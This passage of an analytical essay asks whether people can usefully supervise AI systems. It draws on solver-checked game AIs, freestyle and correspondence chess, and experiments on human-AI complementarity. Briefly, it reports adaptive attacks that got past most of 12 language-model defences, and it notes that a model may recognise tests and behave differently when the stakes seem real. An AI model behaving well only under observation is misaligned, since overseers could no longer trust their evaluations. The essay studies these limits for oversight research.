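A maker might try to do better by training on perfect answers, where these exist. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tried this with Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. For both games, a program called a solver can work out the best moves exactly.

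Kong and colleagues compared programs trained by self-play alone with programs whose training also rewarded the solver's choices. They checked 60 full games of each kind, as well as a few dozen positions reached by random moves:

| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 79% | 0 of 60 | 59% |
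| Connect Four | With solver | 85% | 0 of 60 | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play | 61% | 0 of 60 | 50% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver | 95% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play | 47% | 0 of 60 | 40% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 83% |

On both Chomp boards, the self-play programs played a wrong first move in every game. In Connect Four, the solver's score also favours quick wins, so some of the moves that don't match the solver's may be slow wins rather than blunders.

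The last row matters most for testing. A maker who watched that program play 60 games from the normal start would have found no errors, yet it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it had become brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. They trained only three programs of each kind, on two small games, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger systems.

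*Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes an earlier study in which Romein and Bal used a database of perfect play to check the two best programs for the board game Awari. The programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, although people had assumed that both were almost perfect.

### What makers' tests can miss

General AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks, have no solver to check them. Their makers rely on tests, and even a good test can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a model passes 3,000 test cases drawn at random from ordinary use. A model that fails one case in a thousand would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999^3000). At the usual 95% confidence level, the maker can only just rule out failure rates above one in a thousand.

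In practice the problem is worse, because most tests are not random samples of future use. People write them to cover the tasks they expect and the failures they have thought of. Nobody tested KataGo on large rings during its first three years, because nobody knew they were a problem. A bigger test of the same kind would mostly have added positions that KataGo already handled well.

Makers can also search for failures, as the Go researchers did, by asking people or other programs to attack the model. This finds flaws that sampling misses, but a defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, reports that Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 recently proposed defences for language models. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is the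 same pattern as in Go, although these attackers were trying to make the model break its rules rather than looking for gaps in its skill.

A general model may also recognise that it is being tested. It may still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers who see good behaviour cannot be sure that the model would do the same if it believed the consequences were real.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when the model could behave well or badly and the test is meant to show which it will do. It matters less for blind spots in skill. KataGo would have lost its ring of stones even if it had recognized that the game was a test, because it did not detect the threat.

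### Where an exact check exists

In some fields, a machine can check every answer exactly. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. If a model has a blind spot in some branch of mathematics, the checker rejects its faulty proofs, so the blind spot wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but nobody has to look for mistakes in the proof. Premise 2 is still true of the model in such a field, but it is no longer a reason to have a person check each answer.

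Exact checking is especially useful in mathematics because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Solved games are a less helpful model for other work, since anyone with a perfect solver could let it choose the moves. Even in Go, the exact check comes only at the end, when the players count the score. Wu told Go Magic that the largest board on which best play has been fully proved is 5×5, or possibly 5×6, and that a proof for 7×7 is probably beyond current computers.

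Premise 2 is strongest where there is no exact check, or where the answer comes late. When software clears a breast scan, the health service may learn of a missed cancer only months or years afterwards, if the woman develops symptoms or a later scan shows it. Such results can eventually reveal a blind spot, but too late for the first patients. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank may never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. The software could go on refusing the same kind of reliable borrower for years without any recorded error.

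## Kasparov's observation and the later record in chess

If makers cannot find every blind spot in advance, a person working with the machine might catch some of the ones they miss. The best-known evidence comes from Garry Kasparov, who became world chess champion in 1985 and lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) described an online tournament that two amateurs with three computers won, finishing ahead of a chess supercomputer and of grandmasters (holders of the game's highest title) who also had computers.

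Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process for working with it beats a strong machine playing alone. He found it more remarkable that the same team also beats a strong player who has a machine but a worse process.

The claim about machines is a reason to keep a person involved, while the claim about process bears on which person to choose. If the claim about process is true, a supervisor who is far worse than the machine at the task can still improve on the machine's results, as long as they know how it tends to go wrong. Premise 4, that the person can tell which cases the machine has got wrong, would then be much easier to satisfy.

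Testing the claim about machines requires comparing a human-machine team with the same machine playing alone. Testing the claim about process requires comparing teams that have similar equipment but differ in chess strength and in how they work.

### From León to freestyle chess

Advanced Chess, Kasparov's name for chess in which both players openly use computers, began with his match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a PC with a chess program and a database of past games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. With the computers, the match ended 3–3, and Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off, as The Independent reported. By his account, the programs cancelled his advantage in calculation by catching both players' tactical mistakes.

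The León match is some evidence that a program helps a weaker player catch up with a stronger one. But no program played alone, so nobody could tell whether either pair was better than its program. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 groups of chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that a machine can improve a person's play without the pair being any better than the machine. León kept the format for five years, and according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*, it had a few fans and many critics.

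Machines did play alone in the PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament of 2005, which the German software company ChessBase hosted on its Playchess server. Entrants could use any help, including programs, books, friends and grandmasters. Each side had an hour for the game plus 15 seconds per move. The favourite was Hydra, a chess supercomputer that the tournament's sponsor was developing in Abu Dhabi.

Two Hydra machines entered, and neither reached the quarter-finals. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the 16-processor machine played with no human involvement and scored 3.5 points out of 8. The 32-processor machine, whose operators sometimes intervened, scored 4. The operators had installed a new version two days before the event without fully testing it. An unknown entrant called ZackS came first with 6.5.

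ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Another, Dieb Fritz, was a machine playing alone. It lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. In one of their games, the machine made a pawn advance that fixed two of its pawns on dark squares, where they blocked its bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces over the next twenty moves until the machine had little left except the blocked bishop. ChessBase's commentator thought no computer of the time could have planned so far ahead.

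### How ZackS worked

ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, both from New Hampshire. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with another strong player, by 2.5 points to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about a thousand points below some of the grandmasters in the event, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win without help.

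They had three ordinary computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father. They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they chose a few candidates, usually three at most, that their experience of similar positions suggested or that several engines (chess-playing programs) agreed on. Cramton and Stephen then explored different lines separately. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

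They also knew how the engines tended to play, since Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess. They said they knew how each engine evaluated certain types of position and could get past the "horizon effect". An engine that searches a limited number of moves ahead has to evaluate the position where its search stops, so it misses anything that happens just afterwards. A person can step forward along a promising line and start a new search from there, which lets the engine search further ahead.

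Their one win in the final combined several of these skills. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games and had found a key pawn advance in a recent correspondence game. They chose their move order by guessing how Dobrov would reply. When Dobrov began to spend two or three minutes on each move, they concluded that he did not know the line well. At move 23, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. ZackS instead played a queen move that made it more awkward for Dobrov to advance his central pawns, then made the pawn move a turn later. A few moves after that, Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better. ZackS won, but this does not prove that the queen move was better than the engines' choice.

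The method sometimes failed. In very complicated positions they ran out of time before reaching a clear conclusion, and in the quarter-final they chose a move that nearly lost them a game. In the next game they argued over a decision and missed the best continuation.

### What the tournament can show

Both of Kasparov's claims rest largely on this one event, which nobody designed as an experiment. ZackS's engines did not also play alone, so no one can say how much the two people added. Hydra's poor score is based on eight games per machine, and the larger machine scored only half a point more than the smaller one, even with human help.

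The evidence for the claim about process is weaker still. ZackS won the final with one win and three draws, and the win owed a lot to opening preparation. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the result, because ZackS had also finished a full point ahead of everyone else in both the qualifier and the main event. But Kasparov seems to infer that the grandmasters had a worse process mainly from the fact that they lost. Unless someone can judge a process before the games begin, the claim fits any result.

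"Weak human" is also misleading, because Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess but had far more practice with engines than most people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary chess and in freestyle, and found that strength in ordinary chess did not predict success in freestyle. So Kasparov was probably right that working with an engine is a separate skill, though a supervisor may need years of practice to acquire it.

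### Later tournaments

Hydra did much better the following year. In April 2006, Zor_Champ, a team from the United Arab Emirates that relied on Hydra, won the second freestyle tournament (Nickel, 2006, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*). Vasik Rajlich, an international master (the title below grandmaster), came second using his own engine, Rybka. Rybka playing unassisted, with a different operator, came third. Rajlich's help was therefore worth one place, in a comparison close to the one needed to test the claim about machines.

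Games in that tournament were faster, at 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. The organisers planned to return to an hour plus 15 seconds per move so that people could play a more constructive role.

By June 2007, engines playing alone were doing about as well as teams. Mission Control, a version of Rybka running on 32 processors, came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half of the entrants let their engines play automatically and that five of the ten qualifiers were engines alone, so engines alone qualified at about the same rate as the other entrants. No grandmaster qualified, and ZackS came 54th.

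Nickel wrote that no engine playing alone had yet become freestyle champion, and later researchers report that human-machine teams consistently took first place in the eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. Even Mission Control benefited from human work before the games. Its operator, Sujay Jagannathan, said the machine had improved since the previous final, where it came second last, partly because of better opening preparation. The organisers were by then considering games of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, mainly because many players thought this would give people a better chance to contribute.

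### Regan's comparison of 850 performances

Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used the engine Stockfish 4 to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines in their own events during the same years. A performance is roughly one entrant's games in one event.

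One measure was how often a player chose the move that Stockfish preferred. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The other measure was average error, or how much a player's moves worsened the position in Stockfish's estimate. By this measure, freestyle entrants took slightly under half of the top places.

Average error is a better guide to whether a person helped than how often a team's moves match Stockfish's. A team that compares several engines tends to play moves the engines agree on, and Stockfish is more likely to choose those moves too. The team would therefore match Stockfish more often even if its moves were no better. Regan had already dealt with a related problem. An earlier version of the study used Rybka to evaluate the moves, which may have favoured the many teams that had played with Rybka.

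However, the comparison of average error may be unfair to the teams. The engines with the lowest error mostly played in matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, which is more time than freestyle players had. Regan also included all the freestyle tournaments, in which many entrants were engines playing alone. The study therefore compares two kinds of event and cannot show how much better or worse a particular engine played when a person joined it.

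### A simulated team

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) made a controlled comparison by replacing the person in a human-machine team, which chess players call a "centaur", with a program. The program, Maia, learned from human games to choose the moves that people choose, at a level just below master. They paired it with Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine trained by self-play.

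When Maia and Leela agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, and its score was

(wins + ½ · draws) / games,

so 0.5 means that the two sides were equal. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
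| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team, with a strong engine judging the two moves | up to 0.50 |
| Team, with a program trained to know the partners | 0.54 |
| Team, with an "oracle" that simulates how each choice turns out | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 if it had played its own moves. As a manager, it did worse than the trained program, which was given only the position and not the two moves. The trained program had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to rely on in which positions. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the strong engine judged each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, and so overestimated what its weaker partners could do next.

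This is better evidence for the claim about process than the 2005 tournament is. Knowing the partners' strengths helped more than being the best player, much as the ZackS team may have made up for being weak at chess by knowing Shredder and Fritz. But the trained program seemed to need some grasp of chess, since it paid more attention to pieces under attack than to others. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that a person who knew nothing about the game would fail.

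They then kept Maia the same and used stronger versions of Leela and the opponent. With a moderate gap between the partners, both managers still improved on Leela alone, and the strong engine was now the better manager. With larger gaps, only the oracle improved on Leela, by choosing Maia's move in a few positions where it mattered a lot. Maia was therefore sometimes right where Leela was wrong, as premise 3 requires, but the two realistic managers did not meet premise 4 because they could not identify those positions.

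The oracle overstates how much a person could add, because it had access to the opponent's exact replies. Some of its gain came from that information and would have appeared with any partner whose moves differed from Leela's. In another way, the experiment understates what people could add, because Maia chose its moves without looking ahead, while a real player can think for ten minutes, consult a third engine or ask for a deeper search.

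### Why people had less to add

The economist Tyler Cowen discussed the approaching change in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). Cowen listed four ways for a person to help an engine:

- point it towards the lines most worth searching
- notice where engines disagree and have them look again
- decide how long to spend on a move
- set a trap in opening moves that the opposing program has stored

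Most of the ways a person can improve on an engine's play become harder as engines improve. Engines still disagree, but a person has to search deeper to find a serious disagreement. It is also harder to know which engine to trust. A player might once have known that one engine evaluated blocked pawns poorly and another was good in endgames, but those differences fade as both approach perfect play.

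Whether a person can help a program also depends on the time available. Cowen reported that some players thought people no longer helped in games of ninety minutes but still did when they had a day for each move. In very fast games, people had added nothing for some time and could do harm by making mistakes. Cowen expected something similar in medicine, where a person might help a program read scans for thirteen years, needing more time each year to improve on it, and then suddenly have nothing to add.

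After AlphaZero's results in chess, Cowen called the human-machine team "a loser right now" in *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018). He thought the team might return once several programs like AlphaZero existed, because a person could again look for disagreements between them.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is the best place to look for such a return. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the ICCF's 32nd world championship, described how the work had changed.

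Edwards used to win by finding ideas that were too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In one earlier game, the engines recommended castling because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards realised that this endgame was a draw anyway, because the defender could block the dark squares. He found a rook move that led to a different endgame, and won. In a 2017 game, he played a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. He had thought of the idea himself and checked it with a computer before the game started.

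In the world championship final, Edwards could find little of this kind. Against Sergey Osipov, he planned to force a pawn forward step by step in a blocked position. The first step took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. The game was drawn, and Edwards won the title with only two wins, one of them after a clerical error.

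By then, players had both Leela and a Stockfish that used a neural network, so Cowen's condition of having several strong programs was largely met. Yet winning had become harder. In American Chess Magazine (2023), Edwards also warned players against choosing a favourite opening over a sounder one. Playing his favourite defence with Black now risked a loss, so a human preference that used to be harmless could make the team worse than its engine alone.

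The federation's records show that wins have become rare. The figures below come from ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*, a press report on the 32nd final quoted on Slashdot, and the federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for the last two finals (Tani, 2025, 2026).

| World final | Began | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009 | 101 of 136 (74%) | 35, including 3 by default |
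| 29th | 2015 | 123 of 136 (90%) | 13 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 119 of 136 (88%) | 17 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 126 of 136 (93%) | 10, all because a player died |
| 34th, as of August 2026 | 2024 | All finished games (54% of the total) | 0 |

Ten players share the 33rd title. Each drew every game except the one against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. Edwards attributes the lack of wins to neural-network engines, which he says took over in the two years before 2023. But wins were already rare before then, with nine in ten games drawn in the final that ran from 2015 to 2018.

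These draws are weaker evidence against human help than they appear. Everyone in a final has access to similar engines, and no engine enters alone, so we cannot tell from the results whether a team is better than its engine. Good play by both sides also seems to lead to a draw, so once every entrant plays well enough to avoid losing, further improvement no longer affects the score. Matches between engines have the same problem, and The Spectator notes that the organisers of one engine championship start games from risky, unbalanced positions to get more wins. The table does show that people with excellent engines and weeks to think can rarely find a mistake in the play of others with the same advantages.

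### How far chess is a guide to other decisions

People helped mainly by choosing between engines and by looking past the point where an engine's search stopped. Both depended on engines having faults that people could recognise, and better engines have fewer of these. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that the same will happen in research. It warns that asking a person to approve every action of an AI system may slow science without making it more reliable, and suggests keeping human approval for hazardous or irreversible experiments.

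Chess may make people look less useful than they are elsewhere, because both players can see everything that matters on the board. Kasparov contrasts this with poker, which involves hidden cards and bluffing. A doctor may know something about a patient that no analysis of the scan, however good, could reveal. Even in chess, ZackS benefited from information their engines lacked, by guessing which openings Dobrov knew and noticing how long he was taking. A stronger engine might have made this information less important, but could not have worked it out from the position.

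The rules of chess also never change, so an engine can practise the same task millions of times. In a hospital, where patients and equipment change, a person may notice a new kind of case before the developers retrain the software.

In another way, chess makes supervision look easier than it is, because every game has a clear result within hours or, in correspondence play, a few years. Players could see which methods worked, and organisers could see when engines began to do as well without human help. An organisation that never learns the results of its decisions, as with loans it refuses, could keep a supervisor who makes those decisions worse, or dismiss one who improves them, without knowing it.

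The chess record also mostly reflects average performance. No freestyle or correspondence player trained an adversarial policy against an engine, so an engine could have a blind spot as serious as KataGo's without it ever affecting these tournaments. People may be able to see the danger in a position that exploits such a blind spot, even if they have nothing left to add in ordinary games, but neither the chess tournaments nor the Go experiments tested whether they would intervene.

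## When a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

Unlike the chess tournaments, experiments can measure how much a person adds to a machine, by having people, an AI system and the two together judge the same cases. Researchers call it complementarity when the team outperforms both the person and the machine working alone. Outperforming the person is much easier, since the team would do so if the person just copied a more accurate machine.

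### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a machine and a person each judge 1,000 cases without seeing the other's answers:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| Machine wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the person gets 800. A perfect referee, who picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, would get 960. The opportunity, or the share of cases in which the person is right and the machine is wrong, is 6%.

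No real team has such a referee. Usually the person sees the machine's answer and decides whether to override it. If the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, its score is

machine's score + errors corrected − correct answers spoiled.

A person who corrects 30 of the machine's errors but changes 40 correct answers to wrong ones lowers the score to 900 + 30 − 40 = 890, which is worse than the machine alone. This happens even though the person caught half of the errors they could have caught and accepted the machine's answer in three-quarters of the cases where only the machine was right.

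The person and the machine disagree on 220 cases, and the person is right on only 60 of them. Someone who overrode the machine on a random selection of these would turn almost three right answers wrong for every error corrected. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general rule that if the machine is more accurate than the person and agreed answers stand, the team beats the machine only when more than half of the overrides are right.

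Even a perfect referee can gain only so much. The referee's score equals the machine's plus the cases that only the person got right (900 + 60), and also the person's plus the cases that only the machine got right (800 + 160). The gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these shares:

largest gain = min(only the person is right, only the machine is right).

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) derive this limit in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* and use it to judge how much of the possible gain real teams achieve. The limit can overstate what is achievable because it counts lucky guesses. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will be right on about half of the machine's errors, but no one choosing between the two answers could tell which half without already knowing the correct ones.

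The limit applies only if the team has to choose one of the two answers. A team that pools the evidence behind them can do better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After an alarm from one of them, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both raise the alarm and their errors are independent, it is 83%. A hospital that treats patients only when the disease is more likely than not would act on the two alarms together, but not on either one alone.

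### Why errors on the same cases shrink the gain

The possible gain depends on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are. In the table below, the machine always scores 900 and the person 800, and only the overlap between their errors changes:

| Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the machine right | Perfect referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 80 | 180 | 980 |
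| 40 | 60 | 160 | 960 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 |

If the errors were independent, the person would misjudge one in five of the machine's 100 errors, as of all other cases, and both would be wrong on 20. In the original example both are wrong on 40, so their errors are correlated. Shi and colleagues measure this by the excess joint error,

*C* = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) · P(machine wrong),

which is 0.04 − 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02 in the example. The opportunity is then P(person right) · P(machine wrong) − *C*, or 0.8 · 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.06. Every case that joins the overlap takes one case away from the opportunity.

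Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied what determines how well human and machine classifiers perform when combined, allowing for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence. Shi and colleagues conclude from this and later work that the person and the machine must make mistakes on different cases, and that the team needs a way to exploit the difference.

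The second requirement makes the first one stricter. A referee who always knew which of two equally good judges was right could do better than either, unless their errors coincided completely, but a real team has to rely on signs such as each judge's confidence. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves a limit on how correlated the judges' errors can be if a rule based on confidence is to help. If both judges are right 80% of the time, the correlation must be below 0.8, where 1 would mean that they always err together. For nearly perfect judges, it must be close to zero.

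The person only needs to make fewer mistakes than the machine on the cases that are hard for it, even if they still make many. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) includes a proof that a team can gain even when the same kind of case is harder for both members. Suppose a machine misjudges 2% of 900 ordinary scans and 30% of 100 blurred ones, while a doctor misjudges 8% and 12%. The machine makes 48 errors and the doctor 84. If the clinic sends the blurred scans to the doctor and leaves the rest to the machine, the total falls to 30. A blind spot in the machine offers the same kind of gain, but nobody yet knows which cases to send to the person.

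Current AI models don't seem to make the pattern of errors that a gain requires on their own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that they did not meet the necessary conditions on correlation across a range of real forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models err on different cases from people had little effect.

### How the useful range closes as the machine improves

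A better machine leaves fewer errors for the person to correct. If the machine in the example scored 990 and its errors were independent of the person's, only the person would be right on 8 cases and only the machine on 198. The person would have to find those 8 among 206 disagreements.

Amin and colleagues show that a team can stop being useful even while there are still errors to correct. In their model, a person and a machine estimate a quantity from many small pieces of evidence. Each has some of the pieces, and λ is the share of the machine's evidence that the person also has. A perfectly rational person would allow for this overlap, so the machine's advice would never make the person's estimate worse, and the machine alone would never be a better choice than the team.

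Amin and colleagues instead assume that people treat the advice as independent of what they know. A doctor who has read a test result, and then sees a recommendation that already takes it into account, counts the result twice. The team's average squared error is then

1/*T* + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/*T*², with *T* = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>.

Here τ<sub>0</sub>, τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> measure how informative the background knowledge, the person's evidence and the machine's evidence are. The first term is the error if all the evidence were independent, and the second is the error added because the person and the machine share some of it. The person alone has an error of 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>), and the machine alone has an error of 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>).

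Comparing these formulas gives two thresholds for τ<sub>A</sub>. Below the lower one, (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1), a weak machine makes the person worse, because double counting does more harm than the new evidence does good. Above the upper one, the machine does better alone. When the background knowledge is as informative as the person's evidence, the thresholds are as follows, with the person's evidence counted as 1:

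| Share of the machine's evidence that the person already has | Advice helps the person when the machine's evidence exceeds | Machine does better alone when its evidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 45% | 0 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The team does best only between the two thresholds, and at an overlap of 75% that range has disappeared. Amin and colleagues conclude that a steadily improving machine will eventually do better alone than the team unless people learn to use it better. Training, or a display that separates new evidence from old, would raise the upper threshold. The threshold would also be higher if the person had information that the machine cannot get, because the overlap would be lower.

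The model assumes that the machine's errors are random noise around the truth, so it leaves out blind spots altogether.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

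| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

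People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The shortfall was largest where the AI alone outperformed the person, as it does when people supervise a superior system.

Two of the experiments show the contrast well because they used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 90% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, four points below the AI alone.

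If the errors were independent, the largest possible gain was about 14 points for the birds and 15 for the reviews. The people judging reviews therefore had just as much room to improve on the AI, but they were much worse at using it. Part of that room was probably not real, since their 55% accuracy at spotting fake reviews was barely better than guessing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on their own judgement. In more than 95% of the teams they studied, a person made the final decision.

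Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the task, the kind of AI and the relative skill of the person and the AI explained only some of the variation. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

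Campagner and colleagues found the same division in seven sets of clinical data. The clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept a diagnosis that the AI disagreed with.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Together | Right when they insisted |
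|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 83% | 73% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart recordings | 70% | 59% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 80% | 76% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 81% | 78% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 73% | 77% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 83% |

The team beat both members in the last three rows, where the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI and were usually right when they insisted. In the X-ray study, the clinicians also corrected 10 answers that both they and the AI had first got wrong, but spoiled 16 that both had got right. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the X-ray result rests on only 288 decisions.

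Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the first four rows a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Part of the pattern would appear even if people's behaviour didn't change. When the AI is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so people who are no worse at telling good advice from bad will still make more false overrides. The radiologists reading knee scans were right in 44% of all their disagreements with the AI and in 46% of those where they insisted, so they were choosing when to insist almost at random.

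### Whether feedback would change the result

The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more tasks are now of the kind where teams did worse than the AI alone. But people have also had more time to learn how to work with AI, which most of the experiments gave participants no chance to do.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reanalyzes all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any such feedback.

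Compared with the better of the two working alone, the average effect of combining a person and an AI was +0.12 when participants received feedback and −0.17 when they did not. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. People may find explanations hard to use until they have seen which kinds go with wrong answers.

This evidence is tentative. None of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so those that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The figure of +0.30 also comes from only 24 results, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned over time to follow a better-performing AI if they had useful cues. Following the AI more often can bring a team up to its level, but to exceed that level people also have to learn when not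 to follow it. Feedback is scarce in some of the work that people supervise, such as loan decisions.

### Judging the behaviour of AI systems

Most of these experiments used fairly simple AI systems on narrow tasks. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a much larger test of the work people do when supervising modern AI, with 3,957 questions from eight collections. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

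Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either gave it would therefore have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than the model alone. With a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, that score would have been 76.6%.

People complemented each model better than the other model did. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. On seven of the eight collections, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

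Some of the differences were systematic. In one set of household tasks, people were more cautious than Sonnet, which made them more accurate on dangerous requests and less accurate on safe ones. They correctly refused 48 dangerous requests that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Among the safe requests, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused.

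The 12.7% figure probably overstates the opportunity in everyday use. Shi and colleagues kept only collections on which a trial model scored below 70%, since nearly perfect models leave little to correct. A single supervisor would also do worse than a vote of three. On questions about cultural knowledge, individuals averaged about 60% and the groups 71%. But the raters were not experts, and experts might have caught more.

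#### Choosing between the two answers

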